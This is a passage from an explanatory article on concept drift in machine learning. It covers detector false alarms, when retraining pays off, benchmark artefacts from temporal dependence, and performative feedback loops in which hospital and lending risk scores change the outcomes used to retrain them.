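The same detector settings can also produce false alarms at very different rates with different models. Iovine and colleagues tested the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which raises an alarm when a model's error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far, on an artificial stream with gradual drift. With a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, false alarms came about 238,000 cases apart. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as new cases arrive, they came about 1,400 cases apart. Retraining a model of the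 same type would probably have a smaller effect, but a team that responds to drift by switching to another type may have to choose the detector's threshold again.

### Alarms that lead to more alarms

The formula treats every alarm as a separate event. If responses cause further alarms, the true cost is higher. Let $m$ be the average number of further alarms that each response causes directly. If the team responds to those alarms too, one initial alarm leads on average to a total of

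$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

alarms, provided $m$ is below 1. The total is 1.25 alarms when $m$ is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. The expected number has no limit once $m$ reaches 1. In practice, the team would then be retraining as fast as it could, and the workload would depend on its capacity and hardly at all on how much the world had changed.

Correct alarms, like false ones, can start these chains. If $m$ is 0.5 in the illustration, each real drift leads on average to one extra retraining. If each extra retraining adds 200 errors, the total rises by one error a day at any threshold. False alarms also add twice as many errors at any given threshold, so the best threshold rises by $\ln 2$, from 6.9 to 7.6. The lowest possible total rises from 1.6 to 2.7 errors a day, mostly because of the extra retraining after real drift.

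A constant $m$ is a simplification. In the previous section, when the hospital fully corrected for a false alarm, a second alarm was likely but a third was not. Lowering the threshold probably also raises $m$, because a smaller disturbance after retraining can then set off the next alarm.

A team can estimate $m$ from its own records. Suppose it retrained 20 times and received 8 alarms in the months that followed, compared with the 3 it would expect in 20 ordinary months. The 5 extra alarms over 20 retrainings suggest that $m$ is about 0.25. The true value may be lower, because real drift can also come in bursts.

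Benchmarks are of little use for this estimate. They replay recorded data, so a new model can change its own errors but not the outcomes. Many also don't penalise repeated alarms. Iovine and colleagues count an alarm as repeated, rather than false, if it follows a correct detection within a set window, and they leave repeated alarms out of their scores. This is a fair way to judge whether a detector has found a drift, but a team that retrains after every repeated alarm could still do a lot of retraining with a detector that scores well.

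### Testing many inputs every day

So far the team has watched a single statistic. Monitoring software often tests every input separately, which makes false alarms more likely. If a model has 14 inputs and each is tested independently every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm probability by the number of tests. Each of the 14 daily tests then gets a limit of 0.36%, which brings the daily chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 78%. To hold that chance to 5% for the whole month, the team would have to divide by all 420 tests.

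A stricter limit makes real drift harder to detect. For a normally distributed statistic, the 5% limit is 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, and the corrected limit for 14 tests is 2.91. A drift of three standard deviations in one input would cross the ordinary limit on 85% of days but the corrected one on only 54%.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms in simulated 30-day monitoring periods, using about 30,000 records from the Adult Income data set, a standard benchmark. Each day, Singh compared a batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference set. In the periods without drift, the batches came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. In other runs, Singh gradually shifted the ages by 5 to 20 years. Singh ran each configuration five times.

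Singh tested five detectors. The population stability index (PSI) compares how many records fall into each of ten bins, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all inputs together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones. The table's last column gives the share of drift days on which the detector caught a 20-year shift in age.

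| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 300 | Drift days caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% |

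PSI did so badly on small batches because of how it treats random variation. If $p_i$ is the share of reference records in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of new ones, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Every term is zero or positive, so chance differences between the bins add up. With ten bins, they produce an average PSI of about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records, even without drift. That is 0.045 for 200 records and 0.18 for 50, just below the customary alarm limit of 0.2 that Singh used.

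Larger batches reduce the noise but take longer to collect. The hospital scores about 27 patients a day, so it would need more than a week to collect 200. A team with so little data would do better to change the detector, since KS gave few false alarms even with 50 records. The new detector must also catch real shifts, and MMD with its default settings missed every shift in age, though it gave about as few false alarms as KS.

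The detailed results don't support Singh's statement that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but lowered sensitivity. For KS, MMD and LSDD, the number of false-alarm days is the same with and without the correction at every batch size, and the paper reports detection rates only for the uncorrected tests. The paper also gives the corrected limit for 14 inputs as about 0.7%, although dividing 5% by 14 gives 0.36%. MMD and LSDD test all inputs together, so they don't need a correction for the number of inputs. The argument for the correction therefore rests on the probability calculation, not this experiment.

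### Fewer alarms and higher accuracy

Even a detector with no false alarms and no delay may not give the best accuracy. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves this and gives the example of a very subtle drift. A perfect detector would report the drift immediately, and retraining would then make the model forget useful knowledge to fix a problem that hardly affected its predictions.

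They also prove that the best sequence of changing thresholds is at least as accurate as the best fixed threshold, which must be true if the permitted sequences include ones that never change. But nobody can know the best sequence until all the data are in, so how useful changing thresholds are in practice depends on whether an algorithm can find good ones as the data arrive.

Their algorithm, Dynamic Threshold Determination, treats an alarm as a question to investigate. It runs three models side by side on the next few batches of data:

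- The early model assumes that the alarm came too late. It takes the model as it was one batch ago and adapts it to the data from that batch.
- The reactive model assumes that the alarm came at the right time and adapts the current model to the current batch.
- The previous model assumes that the alarm was false and carries on without adapting.

The most accurate of the early, reactive and previous models becomes the live model, and the algorithm adjusts the alarm threshold based on which one is chosen. If the early model is chosen, the threshold drops to the drift statistic's value one batch before the alarm, so that a similar drift would set off an alarm sooner. If the reactive model is chosen, the threshold stays the same. If the previous model is chosen, the threshold rises to just above the value that triggered the alarm.

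The comparison roughly triples the computation while it lasts, and it requires the true outcomes promptly. Lu and colleagues found that varying its length from one to ten batches made little difference, and they suggest three. They say their method sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, likely because one model can do better by luck in such a short trial.

The paper's most striking result comes from the Airline data, where the task is to predict flight delays. A standard detector called HDDM-W raised 36 alarms, and the naive Bayes model it controlled was right 48.64% of the time. With dynamic thresholds, there were only 3 alarms, and accuracy rose to 58.31%.

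Fewer alarms don't explain the whole gain, because the algorithm also chooses the best of three models after each alarm. The gain also depended on when the model learned. In the 58.31% result, the model learned from every batch, whether or not there had been an alarm. When Lu and colleagues let it learn only after alarms, the same method raised accuracy from 48.62% to just 49.88%. With a related detector, HDDM-A, accuracy fell from 55.62% to 52.17%. If a model can learn only after an alarm, even a false alarm gives it a chance to improve, which it loses when the alarm is suppressed.

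Another experiment on airline delays favours fewer resets. In *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues used about 539,000 flights and varied the probability of randomly restarting their models after each one. The best probability was zero. Without restarts, a Hoeffding tree reached 65.08% and a naive Bayes model 64.55%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lu and colleagues because the models and training procedures differed.

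### When frequent resets help

But there is also good evidence that replacing a classifier without detecting drift can improve accuracy. Researchers often tested a new drift detector by replacing a classifier at every alarm and measuring its accuracy. Albert Bifet showed in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) that a "non-change detector" could improve accuracy in such a test. Komorniczak (2026) reports in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* that rebuilding the classifier after a fixed number of cases gave better accuracy than every real detector in Bifet's study.

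Bifet attributed the improvement to temporal dependence in the data, meaning that cases close together in time tend to have similar labels. In the Electricity data set, a common example, the task is to predict whether the price of electricity in New South Wales is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. The price tends to stay on the same side of that average for a while, so repeating the previous label is right 84.8% of the time. A model trained on only the last few dozen cases mostly learns which label has been common recently. Resetting a model therefore makes it behave more like a rule that repeats the previous label, which can raise its accuracy even if the relation between the inputs and the price hasn't changed.

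Gower-Winter and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on a wider range of data. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for models they never reset, models they reset blindly every 60 cases, and models they reset when the detector ADWIN raised an alarm. ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts.

| Data | Repeating the last label | Naive Bayes, no resets | Blind resets | ADWIN resets | Hoeffding tree, no resets | Blind resets | ADWIN resets |
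|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Forest Covertype | 91.4 | 56.6 | 81.5 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| Rialto | 0.0 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| INSECTS, abrupt drift | 25.0 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 63.2 | 54.9 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| INSECTS, incremental drift | 15.9 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 52.8 |

The Electricity and Forest Covertype results fit Bifet's explanation. On Forest Covertype, where the task is to identify the type of forest on small plots of land, a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label beat every model in the table, including those improved by blind resets.

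Labels persist much less in the INSECTS data, which come from sensor recordings of flying insects. ADWIN was clearly better than blind resets on these data. The resets cut the tree's accuracy on abrupt drift from 54.9% to 40.0% but hardly changed that of naive Bayes. Naive Bayes can make a usable estimate from a few dozen cases, while a tree has to regrow its branches after every reset.

The explanation is different for Rialto, where the task is to recognise ten buildings beside the Rialto bridge in Venice. Repeating the last label is never right in this task, yet blind resets nearly doubled the accuracy of both models, probably because the light on the buildings keeps changing and old images soon become misleading. Frequent resets can therefore be a sensible response to fast, real drift.

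Almeida and colleagues measured temporal dependence with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association between successive labels to 1 for perfect association. V was 0.70 for Electricity and 0.85 for Forest Covertype, and random resets improved the Hoeffding tree on both. The best reset probabilities were 1% and 3% per case. On the Airlines data, V was only 0.15 and resets didn't help.

The parking-lot data look like an exception. V was 1.00, but the best number of resets was zero, probably because the models in this test learned only from the previous day's labels. Knowing that one parking space was occupied helps predict the next label only if the model gets that information in time.

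Gower-Winter and colleagues also tested the value of timely labels by updating online forests periodically instead of after every new case. On Electricity, with updates every 50 cases, the Adaptive Random Forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1%. On Forest Covertype, with updates every 5,000 cases, the Aggregated Mondrian Forest's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.6%. A lender that waits months to learn whether its customers default should not expect to match benchmark accuracy measured with immediate labels.

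Komorniczak found that false alarms and high accuracy can occur together even in artificial data. The main experiment used 500 streams, each with 3 to 25 sudden drifts, and a detector that raised alarms at random. Each model learned from one batch of 200 cases and did not learn again until the next alarm. Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed drifts, but also, weakly, with more false alarms. The probability of an alarm rose with the number of drifts in the stream, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sensitivity.

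An unneeded retraining did little harm in these streams, because the old model had been trained on no more data than its replacement. With gradual drift, several alarms during the same transition could even help, since each one triggered retraining on data from a later stage of the change.

### When a retraining pays

The cost formula can account for both sets of results through $C$. In the illustration, reducing $C$ from 200 errors to 0.2 lowers the best threshold from 6.9 to zero, which means retraining at every opportunity. $C$ is negative if retraining improves a model when no drift has occurred, as happens on the Electricity data, where a reset moves the model closer to repeating the last answer. On the Airline data, by contrast, the model had been learning from every batch, and each reset discarded what it had learned.

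Frequent retraining is therefore most likely to help a simple model that learns from few cases and gets its labels immediately, especially if the labels persist or old data quickly become misleading. It is most likely to hurt a model that needs a long history or already learns between alarms. Benchmarks also leave out some of the work that retraining creates in live systems, including validating and approving each new version. Engineers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether.

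A team can also retrain often without discarding much data. The forest that Gower-Winter and colleagues regularly retrained on all its past data did better on most data sets than the forest that started afresh. When to retrain and which data to discard are separate choices, although a full reset combines them.

For a single alarm, the team can weigh the expected benefit directly. Let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is correct and $L$ the number of days that the changed conditions will last. If retraining would remove all $u$ extra errors a day, it pays when

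$$p\,u\,L > C.$$

If a change causes 20 extra errors a day and retraining adds 200 errors, a change that lasts 200 days justifies retraining when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being correct. If the change will last only two weeks, that chance has to exceed 71%. For the same reason, a shopping site should usually not retrain in response to a short marketing campaign, even when the shift in its traffic is certainly real.

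Some detectors are designed to make this judgement automatically. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes two that signal retraining without waiting for true labels. One treats the live model's most confident predictions on new data as correct labels. It then trains a second model on the original data and retrains it on the new data. Tziouvaras and colleagues define the expected utility of retraining as the average gap between the second model's scores in the two rounds of training, on a scale from 0 to 1. This method is useful when outcomes are scarce, but the score doesn't account for the downsides of retraining, so the team has to allow for them when it sets the threshold. The evaluation measured how well the detectors recognised drift and left retraining to the operator, so the results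 don't show whether acting on the signal would reduce total error.

Almeida and colleagues propose a simpler check that any team with recorded outcomes can run. The team replays its past data and compares its detector with random alarms, a model that learns continuously and never resets, and a rule that repeats the last label. A detector that can't beat random alarms raised at their most effective rate isn't worth using, however quickly it responds to drift. The replay should release each label only when the team would have received it, because otherwise frequent retraining will look better than it would in use.

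## When the response changes the outcomes being monitored

In a hospital, unlike in the benchmarks of the previous section, a model's predictions can change the outcomes that the data team uses to judge and retrain it.

### How a correct warning comes to look wrong

Suppose 100 patients a month have the same dangerous readings, and 50 of them would collapse without early treatment. The hospital trained its sepsis model before the ward used any scores, so the model correctly gives each of these patients a risk of 50%. The ward acts on the scores, and only 25 patients collapse. The observed-to-expected ratio for the group is 0.50, which is low enough to set off a drift alarm.

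Retraining on these records lowers the score to 25%. The untreated risk is still 50%, so the ward now gives less care to people who need as much as before.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) compares this to influenza vaccination. High estimated risks lead to widespread vaccination, fewer people fall ill, and a new estimate based on the later data makes vaccination look unnecessary. The same error can affect a single input. If a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, doctors who see high scores may take patients off it. A new model trained on the earlier prescriptions and the later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

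### From one score to the next

Liley and colleagues set out the problem in a causal diagram. Before the hospital uses a score, the only route in the diagram runs from a patient's readings $X$ to the outcome $Y$. Once staff receive the score, another route runs from the readings to the score, from the score to treatment, and from treatment to the outcome. A model fitted to the later records learns the combined effect of both routes. The original score $\rho_0$ estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, but the refitted score estimates

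$$E[\,Y \mid X,\ \mathrm{do}(\rho_0(X))\,],$$

where "do" marks an action, in this case calculating the old score and giving it to staff. The refitted score correctly describes how patients fare while staff use the old score, but installing the new one ends that arrangement.

For patients with given readings, each score therefore determines the next:

$$\text{score}_{\text{next}} = h(\text{score}).$$

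Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads to more intervention, which lowers the risk, so $h$ slopes downwards. A simple example is $h(p) = 0.5 - kp$, where 0.5 is the untreated risk and each percentage point of the score lowers the actual risk by $k$ percentage points. For the 100 patients above, $k = 0.5$. The table shows what happens to them over several retrainings, and what would happen if treatment were twice as effective.

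| Model version | Score, $k = 0.5$ | Collapses per 100 | Observed-to-expected ratio | Score, $k = 1$ | Collapses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 1st retraining | 25% | 37.5 | 1.50 | 0% | 50 |
| 2nd retraining | 37.5% | 31.3 | 0.83 | 50% | 0 |
| 3rd retraining | 31.3% | 34.4 | 1.10 | 0% | 50 |

With $k = 0.5$, the scores converge to 1/3, the only value that stays the same from one update to the next. The ratio alternates between too low and too high, so the first few drift alarms point in opposite directions, although the patients' underlying risk never changes. With $k = 1$, the score alternates indefinitely between 50% and 0, so the ward prevents every collapse in one period and none in the next.

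Each retraining multiplies the score's distance from the fixed point by $-k$. In the funnel experiment's terms, this is a correction with a gain of $1 + k$. The team means to cancel the deviation exactly, but the change in treatment makes the correction overshoot. The upper limit of 2 on the gain is therefore an upper limit of 1 on $k$.

Liley and colleagues prove a general version for curved functions. If the slope of $h$ at its fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores don't converge unless they start exactly there, and they tend towards a lasting oscillation between two values. Longer cycles are impossible because applying $h$ twice gives an upward-sloping function. Every second score therefore keeps moving in the same direction, and these scores must converge because a risk can't leave the range from 0 to 1. The theorem oversimplifies the case where the slope is exactly −1. The scores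 alternate forever if $h$ is a straight line, but they converge very slowly for some curves that flatten away from the fixed point.

When there is a single treatable factor, such as blood pressure, the slope of $h$ is how much the factor changes per point of score multiplied by how much the risk changes per unit of the factor. Even a mild treatment can cause oscillation if the risk changes steeply with the factor. Liley and colleagues give an example of a small intervention that strongly affects risk. Their formula gives successive scores of 50%, 4%, 43% and 6%, which eventually alternate between about 33% and 9%.

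$k$ also depends on how often staff act on the score. If they follow only half of the warnings, $k$ is half as large as it would be if they followed all of them. A campaign to make staff take the score more seriously would prevent more collapses without any change to the model, but it could also make a retraining loop oscillate when it would otherwise have settled.

If a ward treats only the patients whose scores pass an alert threshold, $h$ has a step. Suppose treatment lowers the risk from 50% to 10%, and a score of 20% or more triggers an alert. The original model gives a score of 50%, so patients are treated, and the retrained model gives a score of 10%. That is too low for an alert, so the next patients go untreated, half of them collapse, and the next retraining returns the score to 50%. The score alternates like this whenever the alert threshold lies between the treated and untreated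 risks.

### A settled score can still be a bad one

When $k = 0.5$, the scores settle at 33%, and 33% of patients collapse. The model is perfectly calibrated, so drift alarms stop. But only 25% of patients collapsed under the original model, which seemed to overestimate their risk by a factor of two. Retraining has made the scores more accurate and added eight collapses for every 100 patients.

The original model also led to more treatment, so a fairer comparison would keep the amount of treatment the same. Liley and colleagues do this for two equally common types of patient, whose risks without treatment are 27% and 73%. Once repeated retraining settles, 42.8% of patients have the bad outcome. Giving every low-risk patient a score of 0 and every high-risk patient a score of 1 requires the same total amount of treatment but reduces the figure to 42.3%. This small difference shows that the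 settled score isn't always the best way to allocate a fixed amount of treatment. A team that judged scores by their calibration would reject the scores of 0 and 1, even though they lead to fewer bad outcomes.

Retraining can also make a better type of model look worse. In a simulation by Liley and colleagues, a crude model with only two risk levels was replaced by a logistic regression, which had the same mathematical form as the true risk. When nobody acted on the scores, the average error was 0.124 for the crude model and 0.056 for the logistic regression. When the crude model's scores guided interventions, a logistic regression fitted to the resulting records had an average error of 0.197.

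The interventions lowered the risk of patients with high scores and let it rise for those with low scores. Actual risk therefore jumped where the crude model switched levels, and a smooth curve couldn't follow the jump. A manager who compared 0.124 with 0.197 might keep the crude model. Liley and colleagues advise comparing both types of model on data from the same period, so that the effect of the interventions doesn't count against only one of them.

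### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse the loop for a much wider range of models. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining then means finding the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model has produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

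Whether this converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity of the data to the model, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change:

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters, and $\gamma$ is the loss function's minimum curvature. When $\gamma$ is large, the loss rises steeply around the best model, so a shift in the data moves that model less.

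Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a single model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In the sepsis example with squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal and $\varepsilon$ is $k$, so this again means $k < 1$.

The score can converge slowly. Starting from 50%, it comes within one percentage point of its final value after 5 retrainings if $k = 0.5$, but only after 31 if $k = 0.9$. A hospital that retrains once a year would probably replace the system long before the 31st retraining.

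The condition also covers self-fulfilling predictions. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high estimated risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. If the risk is 10% without the bank's influence and each percentage point of the score raises it by half a point, the successive scores are 10%, 15% and 17.5%, rising toward 20% instead of alternating. Each retraining seems to confirm the last, and the bank could mistake the effect of its own interest rates for a decline in the quality of its applicants.

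### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest prediction error of any model when each is judged on the data it would produce. The two are usually different, as in the sepsis example with $k = 0.5$.

| Model | Score | Collapses per 100 | Mean squared error |
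|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 25.0 | 0.250 |
| Performatively stable | 33.3% | 33.3 | 0.222 |
| Performatively optimal | 37.5% | 31.3 | 0.219 |

The original model has the highest error but the fewest collapses. The optimal model slightly overestimates risk, because a higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers patients' risk and makes their outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, not to what is best for the patients.

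When predictions are self-fulfilling, the optimal model can overstate high chances and understate low ones. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, people belong to one of two groups, and predictions pull their outcomes further from an even chance. The stable model predicts a difference of $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ from an even chance, where $\mu$ is the original difference and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the predictions' effect. The optimal model predicts a difference of $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If both $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts a 75% chance for the favoured group. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the actual chance to only 77% but makes outcomes more predictable overall. Similarly, a bank could reduce its prediction error by pushing risky borrowers closer to certain default.

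When predictions have little influence, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models' parameters differ by at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. This bound can be very loose. In the sepsis example it equals 1, the whole range of possible scores, but the actual gap is 0.04.

### What the convergence results assume

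Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same distribution of data. This rules out intrinsic drift, which is usually the reason for retraining.

Suppose the untreated risk in the sepsis example rises from 50% to 60%. If the team keeps its model unchanged, the collapse rate rises by the full 10 points. If it retrains the model until the score settles, the rate rises only from 33% to 40%, because higher scores lead to more treatment. A team that looks only at the settled rates would underestimate how much sicker its patients have become.

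The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, each retraining adds a random error. If that error has variance $s^2$, the scores eventually vary around the fixed point with variance $s^2/(1-k^2)$. This is $1.33s^2$ when $k = 0.5$ and $5.3s^2$ when $k = 0.9$, so a loop that converges in theory can still turn small fitting errors into larger swings in the scores.

The other conditions matter too. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss function isn't curved enough, even a tiny influence on the data can make retraining alternate forever between two extreme models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same condition, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma < 1$, for decisions that determine which outcomes become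 visible. A lender, for instance, must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant would repay it.

Alert thresholds break the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in a score can switch treatment on or off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students' likelihood of graduating jumps at the predicted-score cutoff for extra help. They also cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

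Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by choosing at random from the successive models that a learning algorithm produces. They prove that this mixture becomes stable on average no matter how people respond to the predictions. The algorithm must have low regret, meaning that its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on the whole history of data meets this requirement for many standard loss functions.

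For the ward with the 20% alert threshold, retraining on only the latest records makes the score alternate between 50% and 10%. Retraining on all the records gives scores of 50%, 30%, 23%, 20%, 18%, 23% and so on, which settle close to 20%. But whenever the score drops below 20%, the ward stops treating these patients, half of them collapse, and the score rises until treatment restarts. In the long run, patients go untreated about a quarter of the time and 20% of all these patients collapse, compared with 10% if the hospital had kept the original model. Drift alarms would also continue, because the collapse rate in each period is either 10% or 50%, while the score stays near 20%.

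Stability, as Farina and Perdomo use the term, removes the incentive to choose another model when models are judged over the whole history. It doesn't guarantee steady outcomes or good treatment.

Each retraining can also change the direction of later drift. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) simulates this with records of credit applicants. In every round, the applicants' features shifted in response to the current model's weights. When the model was left unchanged, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.2% over ten rounds. A model retrained in every round on fully labelled data stayed at about 71%.

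Retraining worked well when labels were immediately available. But when the model causing the drift was retrained every round, the applicants' features ended up about 18% further from where they had started than when that model stayed fixed. The changes were also harder to reverse. Makowski and colleagues trained a neural network to map the new data back to the original distribution, so that the original model could keep working. After ten rounds, accuracy with this method was 67.5% when the model causing the drift stayed fixed and 65.8% when it was retrained, and the retrained case varied much more between runs.

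Makowski and colleagues suggest retraining less often when labels are limited, since a fixed model causes more predictable drift. Their suggestion is reasonable but still needs a direct test, because their experiments don't vary the supply of labels or compare a range of retraining schedules.

### Loops that make errors disappear

The low ratio in the sepsis example at least gives the team a reason to investigate. Self-fulfilling predictions can instead make a model look increasingly accurate. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices and learns from purchases it recommended. If buyers and sellers move their valuations halfway to the model's estimate, the prediction errors halve, although the model contains no more information about houses than before.

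Veprikov and colleagues describe the whole cycle of sampling, training and prediction as a map that turns one data distribution into the next. They apply it to the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. In the simplest case with a single predicted value, the distribution of residuals after $t$ rounds is

$$f_t(x) = \psi_t\, f_0(\psi_t x),$$

where $f_0$ is the original distribution and $\psi_t$ is a scaling factor. If $\psi_t$ grows without limit, the residuals shrink to a spike at zero, which Veprikov and colleagues call a positive feedback loop. If it shrinks towards zero, the residuals spread out without limit, which they call error amplification. For example, if the residuals start with a standard deviation of 5 and $\psi_t = t$, the standard deviation is only 0.5 after ten rounds.

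The theorem by Veprikov and colleagues covers more general cases in which a curve of this form bounds the distribution from above. It describes where such a loop ends up, but a team usually can't check the bound in advance. As practical measures, they track the density of residuals at zero and the share of residuals within a small distance of zero. Their experiments on two synthetic data sets agreed with the theory.

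A feedback loop that shrinks a model's errors would never trigger an alarm set only for rising errors. Errors can also fall because the model has improved, so a team that sees them fall would need to check whether the predictions are influencing the outcomes.

### Telling performative drift from intrinsic drift

A low ratio of collapses could mean that treatment is working or that healthier patients are arriving. Liley and colleagues say that naive retraining treats errors caused by interventions as if they came from a change in the underlying system. They warn that a team will generally need to observe patients more often to establish which explanation is correct.

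The pattern of drift can give clues to its cause. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) simulated drift with different causes, such as a change in a hidden common cause or in the process that produces the outcome, and found that they affected the data and predictions in distinct ways. But some causes will still look alike, since a new treatment guideline and a ward's response to risk scores could lower the same patients' risk by the same amount.

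Leaving the model unchanged for a while also helps identify the cause. If its ratio keeps moving, something other than retraining must be responsible. If the ratio stays at 0.50, the model may be preventing collapses, or the patients may have changed once and then stayed the same. To tell these two explanations apart, a team has to vary the predictions deliberately and check whether the data change in response.

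Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector on this principle called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. Suppose a lender suspects that approving certain applicants encourages similar people to apply. The detector would work in three stages:

1. It divides one feature, such as income, into bands and ignores the lender's model. For one trial, say 1,000 applications, it predicts repayment for every applicant in one band and default for every applicant in the next. It then swaps the predictions for another 1,000 applications and continues alternating.
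2. Within each trial, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100. For each class, it measures how the density of cases changed when the predictions were correct and when they were incorrect.
3. A Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, compares these two sets of changes. A *p*-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

If approvals attract similar applicants, the number of applicants in a band should grow during trials in which the detector predicts repayment for that band. Intrinsic drift should not depend on the swaps, so over many trials it should affect both groups about equally.

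Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. Clusters generated the cases, and each cluster's weight determined how often it produced one. A matching prediction increased the cluster's weight in a self-fulfilling loop and reduced it in a self-defeating loop, in both cases by a fixed amount called the drift strength. The table shows the results from two additional experiments.

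| Drift strength | Detections, self-defeating loop | Detections, self-fulfilling loop in one class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no performative drift) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

Strong loops were easy to detect, but at the weakest setting the detector reported a loop no more often than when there was none. The false-detection rate in this table is 10%, although the significance level allows for about 1% per test. Across all the experiments, the rate ranged from 0% to 20%, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low. These estimates are rough because each setting had only 50 runs, but a team should confirm a detection before it redesigns its retraining.

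Longer trials made detection easier because the loop had more time to develop. Sudden intrinsic drift did little harm unless it happened more often than the trials changed. Gradual intrinsic drift caused few problems in the tests, but Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that if a cluster of applicants drifts from one income band to another during a trial, the detector can wrongly flag this as an effect of the predictions or miss a real effect.

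The detector also worked less well when another model handled part of the stream. If that model predicted at random, it could take about 75% of the cases before detection fell significantly. A fixed threshold model created its own performative drift. In one set of tests, detection fell from 100% to 58% when the threshold model took 25% of the cases, and to 4% when it took 50%. The threshold model pushed the data towards a stable state, which left little drift to detect. A lack of drift therefore doesn't prove that a model has no influence on its data.

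Ordinary drift detectors gave mixed results. When paired with the threshold model, ADWIN, which compares older and newer data, reliably detected performative drift at all but the weakest setting. It also did better than the CheckerBoard detector, but it can't distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift. DDM, which flags rising errors, failed in every test because a self-fulfilling loop can reduce a model's errors.

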